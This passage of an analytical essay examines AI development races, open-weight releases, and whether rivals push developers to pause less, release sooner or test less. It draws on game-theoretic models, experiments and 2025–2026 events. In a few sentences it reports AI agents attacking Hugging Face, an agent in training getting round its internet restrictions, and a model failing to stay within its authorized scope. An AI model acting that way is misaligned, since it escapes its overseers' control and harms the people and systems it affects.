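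Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is a level ahead with a race in which the other has caught up. If enmity is only moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning with what it has, that state waits, so the gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the state behind has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys a technology it doesn't yet understand, so the risk of disaster falls if it catches up.

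A simplified version of that choice shows why. Suppose the state is certain to lose if it waits. Losing does it harm *e*, its level of enmity, and a disaster does it harm 1. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing without a disaster. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.7*e*, which is less than *e* if enmity is above a third. If the chance of winning were only 5%, with the same chance of disaster, enmity would have to be above two-thirds.

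The two models differ because they treat the trailing side's chances differently. In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. The leader can cut its own safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive, so the runner-up never gambles, and all the danger comes from the leader's inadequate precautions. The wider the gap, the less the leader needs to cut them. In the Stafford model, a state that is behind still has some chance of winning in every period, and its attempt can cause the disaster. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version more safely. Waiting to learn more also improves its chance of winning. Teams in the Armstrong model can't wait because they choose only once.

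Stafford and colleagues say that openness might make two hostile rivals more careful by giving them the same level of knowledge, but might also make a follower that was too weak to be dangerous capable enough to gamble. A release that helps a hostile follower catch up only partway could therefore be worse than one that brings it level. Open-weight models two to ten months behind the frontier could put a state in that middle position.

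In the Stafford model, a state that catches up understands the technology better and can do more with it. Downloading published weights may also give a state less than this. It gains the ability at once, but usually without the training data and code, and it doesn't get the original developer's experience of what went wrong. The state could therefore gain the follower's motive and means to gamble without much of the understanding that would make it safer.

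Another finding is that research that makes the technology safer can make a disaster more likely overall. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if its risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore have this effect, because the states would stop waiting. Larger improvements avoid this problem, and so do improvements made when enmity is already so high that both states would deploy anyway.

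### Developers who copy what works

Armstrong and Stafford assume that racers calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

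Unsafe developers work faster by a factor *s* (here a speed, not a safety level), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they get it 1.5 times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore be better off safe if

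p > 1 − 1/s, or 33%

But a developer doesn't choose for its rival. Suppose it races once against a safe rival and once against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it wins one whole prize and half of another. If it is safe, it gets half a prize from the first race and nothing from the second. Being unsafe therefore wins three times as much, as well as winning it faster, so safe behaviour spreads only if

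p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%

Between 33% and 78%, everyone would prefer a safe race, but imitation leads to an unsafe one. Han and colleagues think regulation would help in this range. Below 33%, they find that restricting unsafe development would make the developers worse off, because the extra speed is worth the risk.

The size of the prize doesn't appear in either threshold. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is worth 100 points per round of work, compared with 4 points of ordinary income. If free models halved the prize, it would still be worth 50 points per round, and developers would behave much as before. To change that behavior, free models would have to make steady income matter more than the final prize. When the researchers make the race extremely long, so that steady income matters more, safe strategies take over at risk levels where unsafe ones had won. Developers can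 then be too cautious about small risks.

The developers in this model of the race all start level, and a gap appears only when one of them cuts corners on safety. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how unsafe behaviour spreads than for understanding what a leader does when a free, open-weight AI model helps its rivals.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks. The results hardly changed when every developer competed with the same number of neighbours, but unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. They suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers. However, their simulations use populations of at least 100, so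 it is unclear how well the results apply to a frontier with only a handful of companies.

### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 participants completed an online version of this race in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

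Winners and tied players could then lose all their earnings in a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows each player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both players stuck to one choice.

| Choices | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
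| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One of each: the Unsafe player | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| One of each: the Safe player | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, two cautious players do far better than two reckless ones, but people still often chose Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that people chose it 56% of the time in the first five rounds across all the treatments.

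Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either prediction. They then added the 10% treatment, and its results differed from those of the other two. The paper's test statistics show more Unsafe play at 10%, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

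The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis after these predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant. After both had chosen Unsafe, players who were further ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of a player's position is hard to isolate because choosing Unsafe also moves a player further ahead, so position partly reflects the player's own earlier choices.

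The rules also encourage players who are behind to take risks, because the loser never faces the setback. A player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe, collect the higher payment each round and risk nothing unless they catch up. A real developer that is behind would not have this protection if its system caused serious harm.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of a single model did.

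Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the language models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Adding players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

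It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are evidence about how language models respond to prompts, and provide very little evidence about how an AI company would respond to a rival.

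### How real developers differ

In the Armstrong model, the race ends when one team wins. So far, real developers have kept overtaking each other, and a company that comes second can earn money and try again a few months later. Losing a round therefore matters less, so enmity in any one round should be lower. But a race with many rounds has many chances to go wrong. A 10% risk of disaster in each of five rounds gives a 41% chance of at least one disaster.

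Another assumption in the models is that safety always reduces speed or performance. But some safety work is part of making a product that customers can use, such as preventing a programming agent from deleting their files. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page similarly said that teams need to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world.

Suppose the Armstrong model also assumed that a team gains no speed by letting its safety fall below 0.5, because the product would stop working. The runner-up then couldn't overtake a leader whose safety is at most 0.5 plus the gap. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8 when the gap is 0.3, and at 0.65 when the gap is 0.15. Halving the gap therefore raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 35%, compared with 40% to 70% in the original model. The original formula is more relevant to precautions that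 customers don't notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The Armstrong model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, because nobody uses the others. This assumption matters especially for open weights. Real developers sell or give away models that trail the leader's. Thousands of people may download an open-weight model that is several months behind, and some of them will remove its safeguards. Even if that model had no effect on the leader's precautions, it could still cause harm that the formula leaves out.

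## Does open release take away the time a cautious developer could spend on safety?

In the Armstrong model, a leader whose rivals are close behind takes fewer precautions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped build that model, asked whether openness brings rivals closer. He used "openness" to mean that developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligent AI.

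### Bostrom's argument

A close race makes it harder to use safety methods that take time. Suppose that designing, building and testing the controls for a new AI takes six months, and this work can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A leader whose rival is two months behind would lose the lead by doing this work, possibly to a developer that skips it.

Other safety methods reduce performance. A safe version of the system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower version until someone found a better method, or could use the time to negotiate a ban on the faster one. With many developers near the front, such a ban is harder to negotiate, and it is more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

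Openness might also speed up AI research as a whole. Bostrom expected safety research to benefit less from openness than other AI research, because researchers publish most safety work anyway. But he thought the overall speedup would be modest, and he worried more about closer competition.

He also gave several reasons why openness might help. Outsiders can work on the safety of a system they can study, and safety research may need outsiders more than other research does, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and developers who expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. If developers are open about what their systems can do, governments and everyone else can plan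 better, although in some models of the race this kind of openness makes racing worse.

Bostrom was also sceptical of the common argument that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. If they all descend from the same code, they may all have the same flaw.

Bostrom thought early openness does less harm, because ideas published long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but if it is free to close whenever it likes, it hasn't made a believable promise to share anything, as Meta's changes of policy have since illustrated. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, but judged that losing the option to slow down was an important drawback.

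This argument applies only partly to published weights. They give away the product of one developer's computing power, but a rival still needs its own computing power to train the next model.

### How long can a leader pause?

A leading developer that pauses keeps its place only until its nearest rival catches up, whether or not that rival publishes its weights. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months.

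On the same index, open-weight models have trailed by three to four months on average. A leader that stopped improving its models would typically lose first place to another closed model after about seven weeks, and an open model would match it about two months after that. Even if nobody published weights, a rival would usually overtake the leader long before the leader finished six months of work on controls.

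But seven weeks probably understates how long a company can pause. Epoch's figure is for individual models, so a lead also ends when a company surpasses its own best model. If half of the 17 changes in the lead happened that way, companies would have led for about 14 weeks on average, and open models would be almost as close behind the leader as closed rivals are. A new model can also take the lead by a margin too small for customers to notice.

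Open releases may have helped closed developers overtake one another, but the period of short leads began without them. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, ended GPT-4's long lead five months before Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model close to the frontier.

An open developer can also be the nearest rival, as Moonshot was to Anthropic in October 2026. But Moonshot would have been just as close without publishing its weights.

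Anthropic has since paused some of its work anyway. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is slightly shorter than the median time in the lead, so a close race evidently leaves room for some caution, but much less than Bostrom's example requires. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

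### If closed developers slow down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier remark by Anthropic that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is". An agreement among the closed developers to pause together would remove that problem. The nearest developer outside the agreement, which could well be an open one, would then limit how long they could pause.

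On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

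Another letter, dated four days earlier, defended open-weight models. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it, including OpenAI, which added its name later. OpenAI has therefore supported both open weights and the means to slow frontier AI development. These positions could conflict if open-weight developers kept working at full speed during a slowdown.

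In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement.

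Open developers could limit what such an agreement achieves. Suppose the critical level is twelve months away at the current pace, and open models are four months behind. If the closed developers agree to work at half speed, they would take an extra year to reach that level, but the delay before anyone reaches it depends on how much the open developers slow down too.

| Open developers' speed | First model at the critical level | Time gained |
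|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Open, after 16 months | 4 months |
| Three-quarters speed | Open, after 21 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | Closed, after 24 months | 12 months |

In the first row, a stricter agreement wouldn't help, because an open model would reach the critical level after 16 months even if the closed developers stopped completely. The agreement can gain no more time than the nearest developer outside it lags behind the leaders, unless slowing the leaders also slows that developer.

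That is somewhat plausible, because a follower that makes most of its progress by distilling the leaders' models would slow down if the leaders did. But nobody has measured how much followers depend on distillation, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth.

Amodei wants China to stay behind during any slowdown, and he supports tighter controls on chips, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In the calculation, those measures would gain time by increasing the outsiders' lag or slowing their progress. Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023. If the gap were four months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, an agreement that left out China could gain only a third of the year that Amodei hopes for.

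Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. A seven-month lead covers more than half the time needed if a year is enough, but hardly matters if the research needs ten years.

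Even the shorter version is politically difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back.

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a narrower rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. One reason to require the longer wait by law is that it exceeds the median stay at the top, so a company that adopted it alone would risk losing the lead.

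A law could bind American open developers such as Meta and Amazon, but not Moonshot or Z.ai, even if those two kept their weights private. Anthropic argued in July that it is irrelevant whether an authoritarian rival publishes its models, and that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese military. But publishing a model would also give it to companies and governments that could never have trained it, and none of them would be party to the agreement.

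### Who has to wait when a developer holds a model back?

A developer can also use its lead to prepare other people for a capability before it spreads. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if closed AI is safe and open AI is dangerous, a six-month lead gives the closed systems time to warn people and help them prepare.

For this purpose, open rivals matter more than closed ones, because a closed developer can still try to stop attackers from using its model.

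Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. It can offer the model through a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with very few restrictions. While it holds the model back, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the model or use a competitor's. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so

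chance of still having no substitute after *t* years = e^(−λt)

Publishing a model immediately would raise a group's chance of having the capability by a given date by the share of the group that would otherwise still have no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year without publication, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. Publication would therefore help defenders more, if both groups found the model equally useful.

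The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication raises the attackers' chance by 82 percentage points and the defenders' by only 22. In either case, publication helps opportunistic criminals most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Whether publication is good overall depends on how much harm each group can do or prevent.

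Commey compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which assumptions the comparison includes, so they are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32%.

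For a head start to work, defenders have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's value of 2.5 for μ, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If rivals' open models reduce the attackers' average wait to four months, so that λ is 3, the chance of success falls to 45%, and extending the head start to two years adds less than one percentage point. On these numbers, one developer's open release removes much of the benefit of another developer's caution.

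But the same open release also gives defenders a substitute. Commey's model can't fully represent this, because it assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. It also assumes that every developer is equally able to delay for a year, and doesn't account for pressure from competitors.

### Protection from a gap

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look more closely at the race to fix software. A laboratory decides how long to restrict a new model to defenders. A defender then has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while an attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model used. Once a patch is out, users take about nine weeks to install it, and the attacker can study the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw.

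The average time for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. The table applies this formula to the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Mythos Preview. It covers a single flaw and leaves out attackers who learn from the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
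| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker still finishes first and has more time before the patch ships. The defender finishes first if only the defender gets the better model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the gap between the two sides' models rather than on how good the models are.

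In the full simulation, moving both the attacker and the defender from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and barely changed the defender's welfare, which went from −13.8 to −13.2. When the attacker stayed a generation behind, the defender's welfare rose to −9.5. The best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two.

The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. The success rate for each step is an estimate from five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, based on benchmark results. The best length for the head start also depends on how much the laboratory loses by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They treat defenders as a single player who gets the new model immediately, whereas Commey allows for defenders who are not on the list. If many of those defenders maintain important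 software, a selective head start protects less.

Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the laboratory chooses to publish, and they leave competition between laboratories to future work. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits. If that is the right measure, attackers could download a comparable model after about four months, well before a 24-week head start would have ended. Under Barry's broader estimate of six to seven months, the head start would have ended shortly before attackers could download such a model.

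## Have open rivals made closed developers release sooner?

A closed developer can also choose to give up a head start by launching a finished model early in response to an open-weight rival. People who think this happens usually cite OpenAI in January 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he would do it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive, promised much better models and added "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He meant that OpenAI would bring some launches forward, but he didn't say which.

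Four days after that post, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the release forward in response to R1. OpenAI said the model came out on its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*.

OpenAI's earlier public statements mostly support the company. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) records Altman's plan when OpenAI previewed the model in December, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025) reports two later updates.

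| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Altman plans to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says the launch is "a couple of weeks" away |
| 20 January | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users |
| 27 January | Altman says OpenAI will bring some releases forward |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini |

Two weeks from 17 January is 31 January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* pointed out at the time that OpenAI had finalized a version of the model and begun the release process by 17 January. R1 can therefore have moved the launch by a few days at most, unless OpenAI had privately let the date slip into February. In that case Wired's sources and OpenAI could both be right, because OpenAI would have kept to the original date because of R1.

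Altman had spoken of "releases" in the plural. A few days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent based on the larger o3 model. This may have been one of the releases he meant, but the December plan gave no date for it, so outsiders can't tell from that plan whether it launched early.

There is better evidence that R1 changed who could use o3-mini. Willison's record of the December event contains no promise to give free users access. Altman made that promise three days after R1 came out, and OpenAI described o3-mini as the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. In March he told Stratechery (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*) that DeepSeek had been "a good wake-up call" and had made him think differently about what to put in the free tier. He said free users would get GPT-5 too.

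Altman was unusually direct for a chief executive in admitting that a rival had changed his plans, but he was talking about DeepSeek's free app, not its published weights. He thought R1 had become so popular because the app gave everyone free access to a frontier model and showed the model's reasoning as it worked. A company with a closed model could have done both, and Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking already showed its reasoning. OpenAI might therefore have reacted in much the same way if DeepSeek had not published R1's weights.

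### OpenAI's own open model

R1 also seems to have pushed OpenAI towards publishing weights. Answering questions on Reddit the day o3-mini came out, Altman said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years (Thurrott, *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*). Asked about releasing weights, he said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

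Two months later, on 31 March, OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months", as Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported. Altman wrote that the company had been thinking about this for a long time but "other priorities took precedence", according to TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI’s First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a reason unrelated to rivals. He said in a statement reproduced by Willison that customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks or run them on their own premises.

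Both explanations may be true. By then, customers who wanted to run a model themselves could download R1. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that OpenAI should respond to DeepSeek's freely available models by releasing its own, Altman said, "I think we should do that."

OpenAI then postponed the model twice. It had planned to publish before the end of June, but moved the target to mid-July because its researchers had made unexpected progress and wanted more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that, a few days before the new target, Altman announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", without giving a new date. In a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025), he explained that once weights are out "they can't be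 pulled back". OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the mid-July target.

The second delay is hard to explain if OpenAI was hurrying to answer DeepSeek. OpenAI could have launched a closed model in July and corrected problems as they appeared, but because it was publishing the weights, it had to find them before release. Its tests included fine-tuning the model as an attacker might, and OpenAI reported that even then the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk in biology, chemistry and hacking.

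The model also did little to advance the state of the art. The Decoder had reported in July that it would roughly match o3-mini, which was six months old by the time the weights came out. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was keeping the methods behind its most advanced models secret, including GPT-5, which people expected that month. DeepSeek probably helped persuade OpenAI to offer an additional, weaker product, but nothing in this history suggests that it made GPT-5 arrive earlier.

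### The weeks after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Three days later Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model and claimed that only Anthropic's Fable was better. The Economist, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "must also sprint" to stay ahead of laboratories that give their models away, but it didn't identify a launch that either company had brought forward.

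The best-documented reactions were political. An association of start-ups objected within two days to the ban the White House had floated. Nvidia's chief executive then published the open letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it a day later, according to RedMonk. Anthropic did not sign it.

New closed models did follow Moonshot's announcement of K3. The ARC Prize Foundation dated its test results for Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) to 24 July, eight days after the announcement. Training a frontier model takes much longer than that, so K3 could only have affected the decision to launch one that was nearly ready. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, began reaching customers on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was seven weeks after the announcement, which is also short compared with the time it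 takes to train and test such a model. The launch of o3-mini can be compared with a date that Altman had promised before R1. There is no similar promise for Opus 5 or Astra, so the order of events is very weak evidence that K3 sped up their release.

### The pauses of 2026

In the same months, two closed developers paused some of their training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

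OpenAI halted work again in September, pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

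The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these cases because the launch was only weeks away. Open rivals were close behind, though perhaps not close enough to worry OpenAI. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 had a standing lag of 158 days on 28 September, and GLM-5.3 may have been somewhat closer. Anthropic was a more immediate threat. Six days earlier it had released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored higher than all of OpenAI's available models on Artificial Analysis' general index. OpenAI still held back its next model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company in second place will always launch whatever it has.

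The training pauses are weaker evidence. Stopping a training run delays a later model but needn't delay one that is already finished. OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it resumed its largest run. The company was also under unusual pressure to look careful because its agents had just attacked another company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer and Brockman debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the attack. Competition may still have shortened the pauses, and a two-week pause might have lasted four weeks if OpenAI had had no close rivals.

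### Why the cause is hard to establish

Developers now release models so often that almost any launch comes soon after somebody else's. In September 2026, ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models, and the big American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12, according to NDTV. Suppose the Chinese launches had fallen on random days of the month. The chance that none of them fell in a particular week would be

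(23 ÷ 30)^16 ≈ 1.4%

An American company that ignored its Chinese rivals would therefore still launch within a week of one of their releases about 99% of the time. If only half of the Chinese models had open weights, it would launch within a week of an open one 88% of the time. R1 and Kimi K3 attracted far more attention than a typical release, so a launch soon after one of them is slightly better evidence of a reaction, but closed rivals were also launching models in those weeks.

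An "original schedule" may also already reflect competition. When OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google had already released similar reasoning models, as Willison noted during the event. OpenAI could have chosen the end of January because it expected one of them to improve its model. In that case, o3-mini would have arrived on schedule but still sooner than it would have without those rivals.

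Companies also changed their launch plans before any open model was close to theirs. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and first planned to introduce its chatbot with that model. He pushed to release a preview with the weaker GPT-3.5 before the holidays instead, and that became ChatGPT. The company still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, but it came out in March 2023, well before R1. According to SiliconANGLE, Wired's sources similarly said that OpenAI had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed with o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024.

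Companies' explanations of their release timing are hard to rely on because, even if true, they are what the companies would have wanted to say anyway. Altman promised to bring releases forward when investors were selling AI stocks because of DeepSeek, and his promise implied that OpenAI had better models nearly ready. Four days later, OpenAI had a reason to deny that it had moved o3-mini's release forward, since outside researchers had been testing the model for safety and an early launch might have looked careless. In 2026, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and he mentioned Meta's delay, which served as an example of a company restraining itself.

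### What evidence would help

Researchers could start by measuring the time between the end of a closed model's training and its launch. If open rivals push closed developers to release sooner, this time should be shorter when a strong open model comes out during it.

To measure the effect of open rivals, researchers could take each model on the day an open rival appears and compare its remaining wait with that of models that had already waited equally long and faced no new rival. Simply comparing the total waits of models that did and didn't face an open rival would give the wrong answer. A model that waits 200 days is more likely to see an open release in that time than one that waits 50, so it would look as if open releases delayed launches.

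They would also need many launches. Suppose the remaining wait typically varies by 30 days around its average (its standard deviation). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 30 days at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 16 launches with an open rival and 16 without. To detect a change of 10 days, it would need about 140 of each. The industry has had only a handful of open releases as important as R1, so this method might reveal an effect of a month but would miss the few days that R1 could have taken off o3-mini's wait. It would miss even more if companies reacted in advance to releases they expected. Moonshot, for example, announced the date for Kimi K3's weights eleven days ahead.

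Internal schedules would be more useful, and a court or a regulator might be able to obtain them. If OpenAI's schedule listed o3-mini for 7 February on the day before R1 came out, and for 31 January a week later, that would largely confirm Wired's account, especially if someone had recorded the reason at the time. A target of 31 January in both versions would support OpenAI. Schedules change for many reasons, as GPT-4's did, so a single moved date would be weak evidence about closed developers in general. Even a few such records from several companies would show whether release dates tend to move earlier after a strong open release.

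## Have open rivals led closed developers to test less or loosen their safety rules?

A developer under pressure can launch earlier, but it can also keep its launch date and test less, or rewrite the rule that would have made it wait. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing times sharply in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. Most accounts of these changes cite pressure from closed rivals, but the wording of the rules could give open developers a good deal of influence in future.

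### From months to days

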